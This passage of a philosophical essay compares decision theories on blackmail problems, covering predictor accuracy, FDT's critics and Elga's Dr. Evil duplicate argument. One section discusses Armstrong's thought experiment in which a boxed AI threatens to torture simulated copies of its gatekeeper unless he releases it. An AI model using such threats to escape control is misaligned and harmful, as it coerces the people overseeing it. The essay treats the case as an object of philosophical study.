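- If the procedure pays, the blackmailer foresees this and runs the program, and the target loses $1,000.
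- If the procedure refuses, the blackmailer foresees this and never runs the program, and the target loses nothing.

So she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she is still responding to the letter, even though she seems to ignore the fact that it has come. From the letter, she learns which of her procedure's answers she is now choosing, namely the one for the situation in which a letter arrives. She doesn't assume that the letter would have arrived whichever option she chose.

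Against a perfect predictor, a target who reasons like this never receives a letter, so her own reasoning rules out the situation she is reasoning about. Soares defends this reasoning in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported the work on FDT.) The correspondent worries that, in the termite letter case, the best strategy before the letter comes seems to differ from the best strategy afterwards. Soares replies that any deterministic agent weighs several acts but performs only one, so all but one of the futures it considers are impossible anyway. He thinks the purpose of deliberating is to make sure the bad futures are among the impossible ones.

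Soares illustrates this with a choice between $1 and $100. Someone tells an agent that she will take the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray has struck her brain, in which case she will also need a $1,000 hospital visit. A follower of EDT accepts this and takes the $1 to avoid the bad news, which makes the statement true. A follower of CDT takes the $100, which shows that the statement was false. He thinks a target of blackmail should likewise act so that the story "this accurate blackmailer has threatened you" can't be true of her.

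The analogy is imperfect. When the follower of CDT takes the $100, she really does have $100. When a target refuses a blackmailer who has made a mistake, the program is running and will publish the information, so her refusal doesn't show that the description of her situation was false.

Soares also relays a comparison to backward induction in game theory from Ben Levinstein, his co-author on *Cheating Death in Damascus*. To solve a game with several stages, a theorist starts at the last stage and works out what a rational player would do there, even if rational players would never reach it. Similarly, the blackmailer must work out what the target would do on receiving a letter before deciding whether to send one. The comparison explains why it makes sense to think about a letter that will never come, but it doesn't show that the target should refuse. In ordinary backward induction, the player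 at the last stage does whatever is best for her from there on. By that standard the target pays, and the blackmailer, expecting this, sends the letter.

### How good must the predictor be?

No actual blackmailer is perfect, so someone whose policy is to refuse will occasionally face a threat. Let ε be the chance that the predictor wrongly expects such a target to pay, and so threatens her. Suppose that a target whose policy is to pay always receives the threat. She loses c every time. A target whose policy is to refuse loses H when the predictor makes a mistake and nothing otherwise, so her expected loss is εH. Refusing is the better policy if εH is less than c, which means that

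ε < c/H.

In mechanical blackmail, c/H is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1%. If the error rate is 0.09%, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, even though the letter in her hand proves that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the error rate is 0.11%, refusing loses $1,100 on average and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% as the rate at which she pays, apparently by a slip, since refusing would then lose only $110.)

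The limit is very different for different demands:

| Demand | Harm | Refusing is the better policy if the predictor wrongly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $150 million | fewer than 2 in 3 refusers |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 refusers |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 refusers |

The researcher with the virus demands so much that the agent should adopt a policy of refusing even if she is a poor predictor. It is much harder to refuse a blackmailer who asks for little and threatens a lot. Suppose the mechanical blackmailer, like the usual predictor in Newcomb's problem, were right 99% of the time about both refusers and payers. A refuser would have a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $10,000. A payer's expected loss would be about $990. FDT therefore recommends paying, so the claim that followers of FDT resist extortion holds only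 when the predictor is accurate enough for the size of the demand.

The formula holds only if payers always receive the threat. If a blackmailer runs his program on one person in 10,000, chosen at random from the telephone book, the chance that he threatens a given refuser is 0.01%, well below the limit of 0.1%. But he threatens payers just as often, so refusing loses $100 on average and paying loses ten cents. If t is the chance that a payer receives the threat, refusing is better only if εH is less than tc, which means ε/t must be less than c/H. The blackmailer therefore has to threaten refusers much less often than payers, however rare his threats are overall.

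Because of this limit, a blackmailer may gain more if she is known as a slightly worse predictor. If her error rate is 0.09%, followers of FDT refuse, and she loses $1,000,000 each time she wrongly predicts that one of them will pay. If they all believe it is 0.11%, they all pay, so there are no refusers for her to threaten by mistake.

On the other hand, each refuser makes threats less profitable for her. Suppose the error rate is 0.09%, so that each payer brings her $1,000 and each refuser costs her $900 on average. Once refusers make up more than about 53% of the people she considers, she loses money overall, and if she knows this she will stop threatening anyone. The people who would have paid then benefit from the refusers without sharing their risk.

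### Predictors who go by outward signs

The calculation so far assumes that the prediction depends on the target's reasoning. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most ways of predicting people don't work this way. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might know how the player has chosen before, or have painted the transparent box in the player's favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind. MacAskill argues that if FDT treats all these predictors like the one who looked only at eye colour, its followers should take both boxes in most versions of the problem meant to motivate the theory.

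A blackmailer could work in the same way. Suppose he has noticed that well-paid people with young children nearly always give in, and he writes only to them. He may be right about nearly all of them, but a parent who would refuse still receives the letter, because the blackmailer knows nothing about how she thinks. Under FDT, she should therefore pay him.

She therefore needs to know how he makes his predictions, and a blackmailer is unlikely to tell her the truth. Let q be the probability she would give, before any letter arrives, that he follows her reasoning and would spare her if she would refuse. Otherwise, he will write to her whatever she would do. In mechanical blackmail, a policy of refusing has an expected loss of (1 − q) × $1,000,000, and a policy of paying loses $1,000. She should refuse only if q is above 99.9%. Someone facing a human blackmailer could hardly be that confident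 that he had modelled her reasoning and hadn't just looked at her salary.

If blackmailers predict what a target will do from her past behavior, refusing today can affect what later blackmailers expect. Causal decision theorists count this effect because it is an ordinary causal one. It gives the target a reason to refuse if she expects more threats, but not if she knows this threat is the last.

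MacAskill also doubts that there is a clear line between following someone's reasoning and merely correlating with it. We can adapt his argument to a series of blackmailers. The first looks only at a target's family photographs, the last simulates her whole brain, and each one in between uses slightly more information about how she thinks than the one before. If FDT treats every blackmailer as one kind or the other, then at some point in the series a tiny difference in method must change FDT's advice from paying to refusing. A defender could reply that dependence on her reasoning comes in degrees. The value of refusing would then rise gradually along the series, and FDT would switch to refusing where that value passed the value of paying, as any expected-value calculation would.

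That reply still needs an account of when two processes run the same procedure, and MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, both calculators compute the same sums in different notation. He thinks nothing physical about the machines determines which description is correct. If he is right, it may also be a matter of interpretation whether a blackmailer's model of the target runs her decision procedure, and whether she should pay under FDT would depend on how someone interpreted the model. This objection is harder to answer than the one about sudden changes, because Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for saying what depends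 on a procedure's output.

### A blackmailer with an old copy

An agent that follows CDT could try to solve this problem by committing in advance to refuse, but it has to commit early enough. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a third case, retro blackmail. The researcher with the virus has already obtained the trading agent's original source code, and the agent knows this. Before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself, without losing anything, so that it will certainly refuse. The researcher knows about this chance and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will take it.

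The agent's losses depend on what it does and on what she has predicted:

| | She predicts that it will commit itself | She predicts that it won't |
|---|---|---|
| It commits itself to refusing | No virus, $0 | Virus and refusal, $150 million |
| It doesn't | No virus, $0 | Virus and payment, $100 million |

An agent that follows CDT reasons that the predictor based her prediction on a copy of its code that it can no longer affect. If she predicted that it would commit to refusing, there will be no virus and committing makes no difference. If she didn't, the virus is coming, and a commitment to refuse could cost the agent $50 million. It therefore declines to commit. The predictor foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the agent were certain the copy would decline, it would pay as much as $49 million to stop someone from installing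 the commitment.

This is the argument from dominance again, and it can be disputed on the same grounds. Under FDT, the agent reasons that the copy is deciding the same question in the same way and so reaches the same decision. If the prediction is accurate, the top right and bottom left cells of the table can't occur. The agent therefore compares losing nothing with losing $100 million, and commits itself.

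Choosing among policies doesn't solve the problem if the agent judges them by what they cause. A version of CDT that chooses policies this way would refuse in counterfactual blackmail, where the agent can treat its policy as having been in place before the researcher looked. It would still pay in retro blackmail, because the researcher predicts from the agent's old code, which nothing the agent does afterwards can affect. More generally, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself would make itself refuse blackmailers who study it from then on, but still pay those who studied it earlier.

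A human target could be in a similar position if a blackmailer finished compiling a file on her last year and will decide from the file alone whether to threaten her. A causal decision theorist who learns about him tonight has no reason to swear that she will refuse, because the oath won't get into the file. She does have a reason if he might check on her again tomorrow. A follower of FDT would agree with the causal decision theorist if the file isn't detailed enough to show how she reasons about such oaths, and most files presumably aren't.

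### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has come?

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to FDT's advice to refuse. In his example, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and she is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Under FDT she should refuse, because someone who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz asks how that is even relevant, since she has already received it and not being blackmailed "isn't on the table."

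An advocate of FDT will answer that people who refuse do better, but that depends on which people we count. Take a million refusers and a million payers in mechanical blackmail, with an error rate of 0.09%. The blackmailer threatens 900 of the refusers, who lose $1,000,000 each, or $900 million in all. She threatens all the payers, who lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in all. The refusers as a group lose $100 million less, but each of the 900 who were threatened would have saved $999,000 by paying.

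When a reader argued that situations where refusing does worse are also less likely, Schwarz agreed that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By this test, only people who have received a threat matter, because only they have to choose between paying and refusing. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

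Schwarz compares what each of the 900 refusers lost with what she would have lost in the same situation if she had paid. This avoids the mistake from the termite case, where the payers who received a letter were simply luckier than the refusers.

Making the predictor more accurate doesn't settle the disagreement. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn quotes a version of the blackmail case by the writer omnizoid, in which the chance that the blackmailer picks someone who would refuse is 1 in 10^100. This makes refusing an even better policy, because people who would refuse are almost never threatened. But it doesn't help someone who would refuse and is threatened anyway.

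MacAskill turns the objection into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should choose the one that is best for her. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he gives a case to show that FDT doesn't.

The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to see which box she would choose, and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note saying that she expected the person to take the right box, so the bomb is in the left.

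Under CDT or EDT, the person pays $100 and lives. MacAskill argues that under FDT she takes the left box and burns. If her procedure chose the left box, the predictor would almost certainly have put nothing in it, and she would have saved $100. With c at $100 and ε at 1 in 10^24, the limit implies that choosing the left box is better policy unless dying is worse for her than losing $10^26.

Abram Demski, who works on related theories, replied to MacAskill that a decision problem should include an account of how people get into it, and that we should judge a policy by its expected results across everything that account allows. The stated error rate in the bomb case implies that there are other possible outcomes, and in nearly all of them someone who takes the left box finds it empty. Taking the left box is an excellent policy when judged across all these outcomes, and someone who faces the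 bomb despite having that policy has been extraordinarily unlucky.

MacAskill had anticipated this defence and offered a counterexample. Someone at first thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and learns that she prefers hummus. He argues that if she had to do what was best according to her earlier beliefs, she would order avocado. Demski answers, it seems correctly, that the woman's earlier self could have adopted the policy of ordering whichever one she turned out to like, which is better than ordering avocado regardless. So judging policies by earlier beliefs doesn't mean ignoring what one has learned since.

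Another commenter pointed out that the bomb case doesn't specify whether the simulated person saw a bomb. If she saw an empty left box, the prediction was about how she would respond to an empty box, so the real person can take the right box when she sees a bomb without making the prediction less favourable. Blackmail doesn't have this ambiguity, because the blackmailer has to predict what the target will do when she receives the threat.

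So the objection still applies to the case of the letter. A target who knows that the program is running, and that only $1,000 will stop it, violates Guaranteed Payoffs if she refuses. Demski's reply explains how refusing helps her, but only in situations she now knows she isn't in. MacAskill doesn't see why she should judge her act by how she would have fared in them. Advocates of FDT reject his principle when someone has predicted the act, and Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

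### Can a rational disposition lead to an irrational act?

Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles a much older proposal in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. On this view, if a target does best by being disposed to refuse, refusing is rational even on the rare occasion when it ruins her.

Derek Parfit denied this. In one example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He says he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. The robber can't influence him with threats now, and has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man says and does under its influence is not. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, and that a disposition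 can be beneficial without every act it produces being rational.

MacAskill agrees with Parfit on this point, but he finds the phrase "rational irrationality" misleading because the act and the disposition are different things. He suggests applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we want to assess. On this view, paying the blackmailer is the right act even though it is right to be someone who would refuse him.

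This division seems sensible, but it leaves the target with a practical problem. If she believes that refusing is irrational, and she acts rationally, she will pay when the letter comes. A good predictor will know this, however sincerely she admires people who refuse. She needs something like Parfit's drug to make herself refuse even though she will then think refusing is a mistake. Gauthier's target doesn't need it, because she doesn't think refusing is a mistake.

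Schwarz thinks that feelings can also deter threats. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion, and both would suffer if he refused to pay and exposed her as a blackmailer. If Donald is proud enough to prefer ruining them both to giving in, CDT tells him to refuse, and Stormy does better to leave him alone. In mechanical blackmail, a target would need to value her defiance at more than $999,000. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have favoured such feelings. For a world like ours, he would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about what happens to others.

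A proud target gets the protection without a new decision theory, as long as the blackmailer can tell that she is proud. But unlike someone who follows FDT, she ignores the error rate. She refuses whether it is 0.09% or 5%, and at 5% a policy of refusing costs her $50,000 on average to avoid losing at most $1,000. She may not regret the money, given how much she now cares about defiance, but someone who cares only about money has no reason to want to become like her while the error rate is that high.

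Perhaps, then, FDT is better understood as a theory of commitment than as a theory of choice. MacAskill says it is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly. As he reads it, FDT assesses an act by whether it fits the procedure that would serve the agent best. On this reading, a causal decision theorist could accept the limit c/H. She would use it, before a predictor has studied her, to decide which threats to bind herself to refuse.

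Yudkowsky and Soares go further, saying that followers of FDT don't need to bind themselves because they always act as they would have committed themselves to act. Suppose someone has never thought about blackmail before an almost perfect predictor demands $1 from her. A theory of commitment gives her no reason to refuse, since she has made no commitment. Under FDT she should refuse anyway, even though the release of her secret will ruin her.

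## What if you might be the threatener's simulation?

Suppose a blackmailer predicts what his target will do by simulating her in such detail that the simulated woman has all her memories, opens the same letter and wonders whether to pay. As Treutlein (2017) points out in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, the simulation would no longer serve its purpose if people knew whether they were in it. So a target holding the letter can't tell whether she is the original or the copy, even if she knows that both exist. This is called *self-locating uncertainty*.

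Under CDT, the target ignored the blackmailer's prediction because he had already made it and nothing she did could affect it. But if she is the copy, he hasn't made it yet, and her answer will cause him to predict either compliance or refusal.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates the player once, the player thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation or the real player, and she would want the real player to be rich either way. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so a causal decision theorist takes one box without believing that she can affect the past. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, he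 would have given a much larger sum to anyone he expected to pay on tails. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that causal decision theorists who reason this way might also pay in that case.

This argument depends on how the predictor works. *Notes on can you control the past* describes a weaker predictor called Omicron, who can't foresee what someone would draw but can easily foresee whether she would take one box. Omicron may run her decision procedure on a simplified version of the problem, but he doesn't recreate her experiences, such as feeling the wind on her face. Since she has such experiences, she can be sure she isn't that calculation, so under CDT she should still take both boxes.

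The answer also depends on what the copy wants. If the predictor will switch the simulation off once she has answered, and she cares only about herself, the money in the real box is worth nothing to her. Only the chance that she is real then matters, so taking both boxes is better by $500. A threatener can avoid this difficulty by threatening the copy herself.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and both are now reading the message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him.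 Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. Dr. Evil might reason that he is out of reach on the moon and that what happens to Dup won't affect him, but Dup would reason the same way and be wrong.

Nobody in this story predicts anything, and nothing Dup does affects what happens on the moon. If the reader of the message is Dup, surrendering directly causes him to be spared, but if he is Dr. Evil, he gives up his plan for nothing. CDT and EDT can therefore recommend the same choice once he knows how likely he is to be Dup.

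### Why should the two be equally likely?

Elga bases his answer on a principle he calls Indifference, which says that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." *Credence* is degree of belief. A *centered world* is a complete description of a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, like the "you are here" arrow on a map. Two centered worlds are *similar* if they describe the same possible world and the marked people can't tell their situations apart from the inside.

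The principle applies only when someone is dividing her belief among the people she might be, or the times it might be, within one possible world. She doesn't have to give even odds to being a brain in a vat, because the vat and her ordinary life belong to different possible worlds, and she may find one far more plausible than the other.

Elga defends it with a story about Al. Researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate Al while he sleeps, whichever way it lands. When he wakes, the coin may have landed heads or tails, and he may be Al or the duplicate, so there are four possibilities. The toss doesn't affect whether he is Al or the duplicate, so if he learned that he was Al, he should still think heads 10% likely.

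Now suppose the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes should again think heads 10% likely, because he has learned nothing about the coin. Remembering being Al is no reason for him to think heads more likely, since someone was going to wake up with those memories however the coin landed.

So heads has the same 10% probability whether we compare "heads and Al" with "tails and Al" or with "tails and the duplicate". The two tails possibilities must then be equally likely. Since the toss doesn't bear on who he is, the two heads possibilities are equally likely too. Al's chance of being the duplicate is therefore one half.

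Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the step in which only one person wakes up. Before he slept, Al had good reason to give heads a probability of 10%. Afterwards, heads is true if and only if he is Al, and he has no good basis for giving that an exact probability. Weatherson compares him to Jane, who knows nothing about the six horses in a race but knows that Mack rolls a die to decide which one to back. When she hears that Mack has won, "the die landed on 2" becomes equivalent to "horse 2 won the race", and she may no longer be entitled to give the die landing on 2 a probability of exactly one in six.

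Weatherson's broader complaint is that Indifference confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability. Nobody has a similar reason to assign a definite probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks being unable to tell who you are is like the nuclear case. He would represent Al's belief by a range of probabilities, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8, which still treats the two possibilities alike.

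He also argues that Indifference leads to paradoxes. In one, Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him as he was when he entered the room, tells them the same story and rolls again. He keeps doubling the group until a 6 comes up, and then tortures the latest group. A man hearing the story has a one in six chance of torture according to the die, but more than one half according to Indifference, because the last group always outnumbers all the earlier ones combined. Weatherson traces the conflict to the mere possibility that the die never lands on 6 and there are infinitely many duplicates. A defender of Indifference can avoid the paradox by giving up the rule that if something is more than 50% likely in every possible case, it is more than 50% likely overall, but Weatherson finds that rule more plausible than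 Indifference.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept the principle but think Elga's argument for it is circular. Suppose Al starts 90% confident that he is Al. When he learns that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, the two possibilities are equally likely (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he initially thought he was equally likely to be either man, which is what Elga set out to prove. Azhar and colleagues still consider equal credence a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour one possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) also says that the principle must rest on plausibility assumptions,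 since the laws of probability don't imply it.

These criticisms weaken Elga's proof more than his conclusion. Dr. Evil would need to be confident that he isn't Dup to ignore the message, and neither criticism gives him a reason to be.

### How many copies does the threatener need?

Suppose there are n copies, and the threatener will inflict a harm T on each copy who refuses. Giving in costs the original L and costs a copy nothing. The target cares only about what happens to herself. By Indifference, her credence that she is a copy is n/(n + 1). If she refuses, her expected loss is nT/(n + 1). If she complies, it is L/(n + 1). Complying is therefore better if

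L < nT.

With one copy, Dr. Evil should surrender if losing his plan is less bad for him than torture. If losing it would be three times as bad as torture, he should refuse to surrender when there are one or two copies and surrender when there are four.

Weatherson's ranges make the advice less definite. Let torture be 100 times as bad as a small unit of harm. If Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, he should surrender on every value in the range when L is below 25 units, and refuse on every value when L is above 400. Between 25 and 400, the answer depends on which value he uses, so he needs a further rule to decide.

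Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself. He could have filled his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. On reading the message, he would then think that he was probably one of those brains. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that suffer if they don't surrender, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions. If he has m brains and the Force has n, surrendering is better only if L < (n − m)T, so whether Dr. Evil destroys the Earth may depend on which side can make more brains.

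Elga also stipulates that the Force tells the truth, but most targets would doubt a stranger who claimed to have copied them. Suppose the target thinks there is one chance in a million that a threatener has made a billion copies of her. Indifference determines how she should divide her belief among the people in a world with copies, but not how likely such a world is. If she keeps that likelihood at one in a million, she is almost certainly not a copy, and she should give in only if T is at least about a million times L. If she instead gives each possible world extra weight for every person in it who could be her, the world with a billion copies gains so much weight that she is about 99.9% likely to be a copy, and she should give in if L is less than 1,000 times T.

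Elga's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem favours the second method. In that problem, researchers wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Elga argues that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of one third. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out that Indifference alone doesn't imply this, because it makes the two tails awakenings equally likely but doesn't compare them with the heads awakening. The paper also calls the tendency to favour worlds with many duplicates somewhat unsettling. A target who favours such worlds is vulnerable to a version of Pascal's mugging in which the mugger overcomes her disbelief by claiming to have made more copies of her.

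The calculation also changes if the target cares about other people. Dr. Evil's surrender saves the Earth, so a kinder Dr. Evil would have even more reason to surrender. But suppose the target is a guard on the moon who can stop such a bomb, and the threatener wants her to let it through. Let D be how bad she considers the bomb's effects on others. She should comply only if L + D is less than nT. If she considers the destruction of the Earth ten billion times as bad as her own torture, the threatener needs more than ten billion copies.

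Under CDT, caring about the other copies doesn't change this result, because each copy's answer determines only what happens to that copy. If the original's answer instead determined what happened to all the copies, a guard who cared about them would have a reason to give in even if she knew she was the original.

### A threatener that simulates the person it threatens

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong posed a version that combines both kinds of threat. An artificial intelligence asks a man called Dave to release it. It says that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. If Dave cares only about himself, he can ignore this threat. The AI then adds that it will put every copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, let each live through the conversation, and torture only those who refuse to release it. It asks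 Dave how sure he is that he isn't one of the copies.

With three million copies, Indifference gives Dave about one chance in three million of being the original. If he believes the AI and cares only about himself, he should refuse only if releasing it would be worse for the original than three million times a thousand years of torture. If he thinks its release would be a disaster for everyone else, he, like the guard on the moon, should also weigh that harm against giving in.

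Some readers doubted that the AI could copy Dave. One compared reconstructing a person from a short typed conversation to compressing a film into a few hundred bytes. This is a good reason to doubt that faithful copies of Dave exist, but whether that protects him depends on how he treats worlds with many copies.

Another reader said he would always press the reset button immediately, so any AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know the threat was pointless. This is FDT's case for refusing, and it works against a strategic threatener. But the AI may have to simulate him to find out that he would press the button. The man reading the threat may be that simulation, in which case his determination protects the original but not him.

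Pressing the button might also seem to save the copies. Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that the AI could claim to have already tortured or spared them, depending on what its simulation of Dave did. A Dave who cared about the copies and knew he was the original would then be in the same position as the warehouse owner. He would count their suffering as a reason not to refuse under EDT or FDT, but not under CDT.

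The AI could also simulate only people who resemble Dave but would give in. The reader who raised this possibility thought it could still turn out badly, but saw that it wouldn't make someone who refuses likely to be a copy. If every simulated person gives in, anyone who refuses can infer that he isn't simulated.

Another reply uses Elga's brain race for defence. Dave resolves that if he ever has a powerful AI of his own, it will use a large part of a galaxy to simulate people in his present situation and reward those who refuse with a surprise party and a blissful life. If there are m of these copies and the reward is worth B to each, giving in is better only if L + mB is less than nT. The reader who proposed this admitted that it won't help someone who thinks torture is vastly worse than bliss is good. Dave must also believe that he will one day have the power and will keep his resolution.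 And if he can count on future simulations that reward refusal, he has to consider who might run simulations that reward giving in.

Another participant proposed a threat for which CDT and EDT again give different answers. The AI will make the copies only if the original refuses, and it will torture them whatever they answer. If Dave is a copy, nothing he does can save him, so under CDT a self-interested Dave refuses. But suppose the copies answer as the original does. If Dave gives in, the original gave in too, so there are no copies and Dave is the original. If he refuses, he is almost certainly a copy awaiting torture. Under EDT he gives in whenever L is less than nT/(n + 1), although giving in can't save anyone who already exists.

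### When one simulation decides whether to threaten you

In Elga's case and most of Armstrong's, the copies face harm themselves. A blackmailer could instead use a simulation only to decide whom to threaten. The calculation given here for this case is new in this form and does not come from anyone named above.

The blackmailer simulates the target receiving his letter. If the simulated woman pays, he sends the letter to the original. If she refuses, he leaves the original alone. He does nothing to the simulated woman either way, and both women care only about what the original loses. As before, c is the cost of paying and H is the harm that follows if the original refuses. Let s be the target's credence, with the letter in her hand, that she is the simulation. If the original would pay on receiving the letter, her losses are as follows:

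| | The target is the simulation | The target is the original |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | The letter goes out, and the original loses c | She loses c |
| She refuses | No letter goes out, and the original loses nothing | She loses H |

Paying has an expected loss of c, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − s)H, so refusing is better by c − (1 − s)H. If this difference is negative, paying is better.

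The value of s depends on what sort of person she is. If she is a settled refuser, the blackmailer never writes to the original. Anyone reading the letter must be the simulation, so s is 1. She refuses, because paying would cause the blackmailer to write to the original, who would lose at least c. (She would in fact lose H, since she is a settled refuser too.)

If the target is a settled complier, the simulation and the original both read the letter, so by Indifference s is one half. Refusing is then better by c − H/2, so she pays if H is more than 2c. With the stakes of mechanical blackmail, paying costs $1,000 and refusing has an expected cost of $500,000.

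Under CDT, both dispositions are self-confirming, because what each agent expects herself to do gives her good reason to do it. The refuser does better, since she loses nothing while the complier loses $1,000. But the complier can't get the refuser's outcome by changing one answer, because there is an even chance that she is the original and the letter is real.

The more simulations the blackmailer runs, the stronger her reason to refuse. Suppose he runs k simulations and writes to her only if she pays in all of them. A settled complier then has one chance in k + 1 of being the original, so she refuses if H/(k + 1) is less than c. With the same stakes, she switches to refusing once he runs 1,000 simulations.

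EDT gives different advice from CDT here. Suppose the simulation and the original always answer alike. If the target refuses, she can conclude that no letter went to the original, so the expected loss is zero, but if she pays, she can conclude that the original loses $1,000. EDT therefore tells her to refuse, although it would tell her to pay in ordinary mechanical blackmail, where she knows that the threat is real. This fits Treutlein's claim that uncertainty about being in a simulation makes decision theories "more updateless", or closer to choosing as one would have chosen before the letter came. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* says that such uncertainty would make both EDT and CDT updateless in that problem. It doesn't always have that effect, since a settled complier who follows CDT still pays in the blackmail case.

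CDT also doesn't always lead a refuser to the better policy. Suppose the simulation is imperfect, and the blackmailer writes to 1% of the people whose simulations refuse. With the same stakes, paying is then the better policy. But a settled refuser who reads the letter is still about 99% likely to be the simulation. If she is, paying would cause the blackmailer to write to the original, who would refuse and lose $1,000,000. She refuses because changing her answer wouldn't change the original's.

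These results also require the simulated woman to care about the original. Suppose instead that each woman cares only about herself, and that the blackmailer switches the simulation off whatever she says. Then her answer affects her only if she is the original, in which case paying saves her from the larger loss. So even a small chance of being the original is enough to make her pay. The simulation reasons the same way, and when the blackmailer sees her pay, he writes to the original.

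## What if the threatener will punish refusal regardless?

A policy of refusing protects a target only if the threatener takes it into account, as a strategic threatener does. A committed threatener ignores it, and he may have committed himself so that targets like her would have to take his policy into account instead.

Schelling argued that the power to constrain an opponent in bargaining may depend on the power to bind oneself. The target of a threat can bind herself to refuse, and the threatener can bind himself to punish refusal, each hoping that the other will adapt.

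The last of Ellsberg's four ways to make a threat believable was to be irrational or appear to be, and he gave Hitler as an example of someone who was irrational. A target who refuses is in equal danger from a man who has bound himself to punish her and a man who will punish her out of rage. Ellsberg concluded that the answer to successful blackmail is an art outside the scope of logic, because each side's estimates of the payoffs and risks are subjective.

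### Two stable outcomes and a collision

Suppose the target loses 1 if she complies and 10 if the threatener carries out the threatened harm. The threatener gains 1 if she complies and loses 2 if he carries out the harm. A strategic threatener predicts her perfectly and leaves refusers alone. The table lists her payoff first, then his.

| | He is strategic | He is committed |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
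| She complies | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

Two policies form an *equilibrium* if neither party would do better by changing only their own. "Refuse, strategic" is an equilibrium because she would lose 1 by complying and he would lose 2 by punishing her. "Comply, committed" is also an equilibrium, because she would lose 10 instead of 1 by refusing, and he would gain nothing by becoming strategic, since she pays him either way.

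The equilibrium in which she complies is less secure. Commitment never pays him more than being strategic in this table, and it pays him less if she refuses. A commitment that she neither sees nor expects can therefore only hurt him. (If he were an imperfect predictor who overlooked one complier in 20, being strategic would earn him only 0.95 from compliers, and commitment would have a small advantage.)

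The main reason to commit is that the other party may see it and respond. If the threatener first commits to punishing refusal and his target knows it, she complies and he gains 1. If she first commits to refusing and he knows it, he leaves her alone and she loses nothing. So each would like to commit first. If both commit without seeing the other's policy, she loses 10 and he loses 2.

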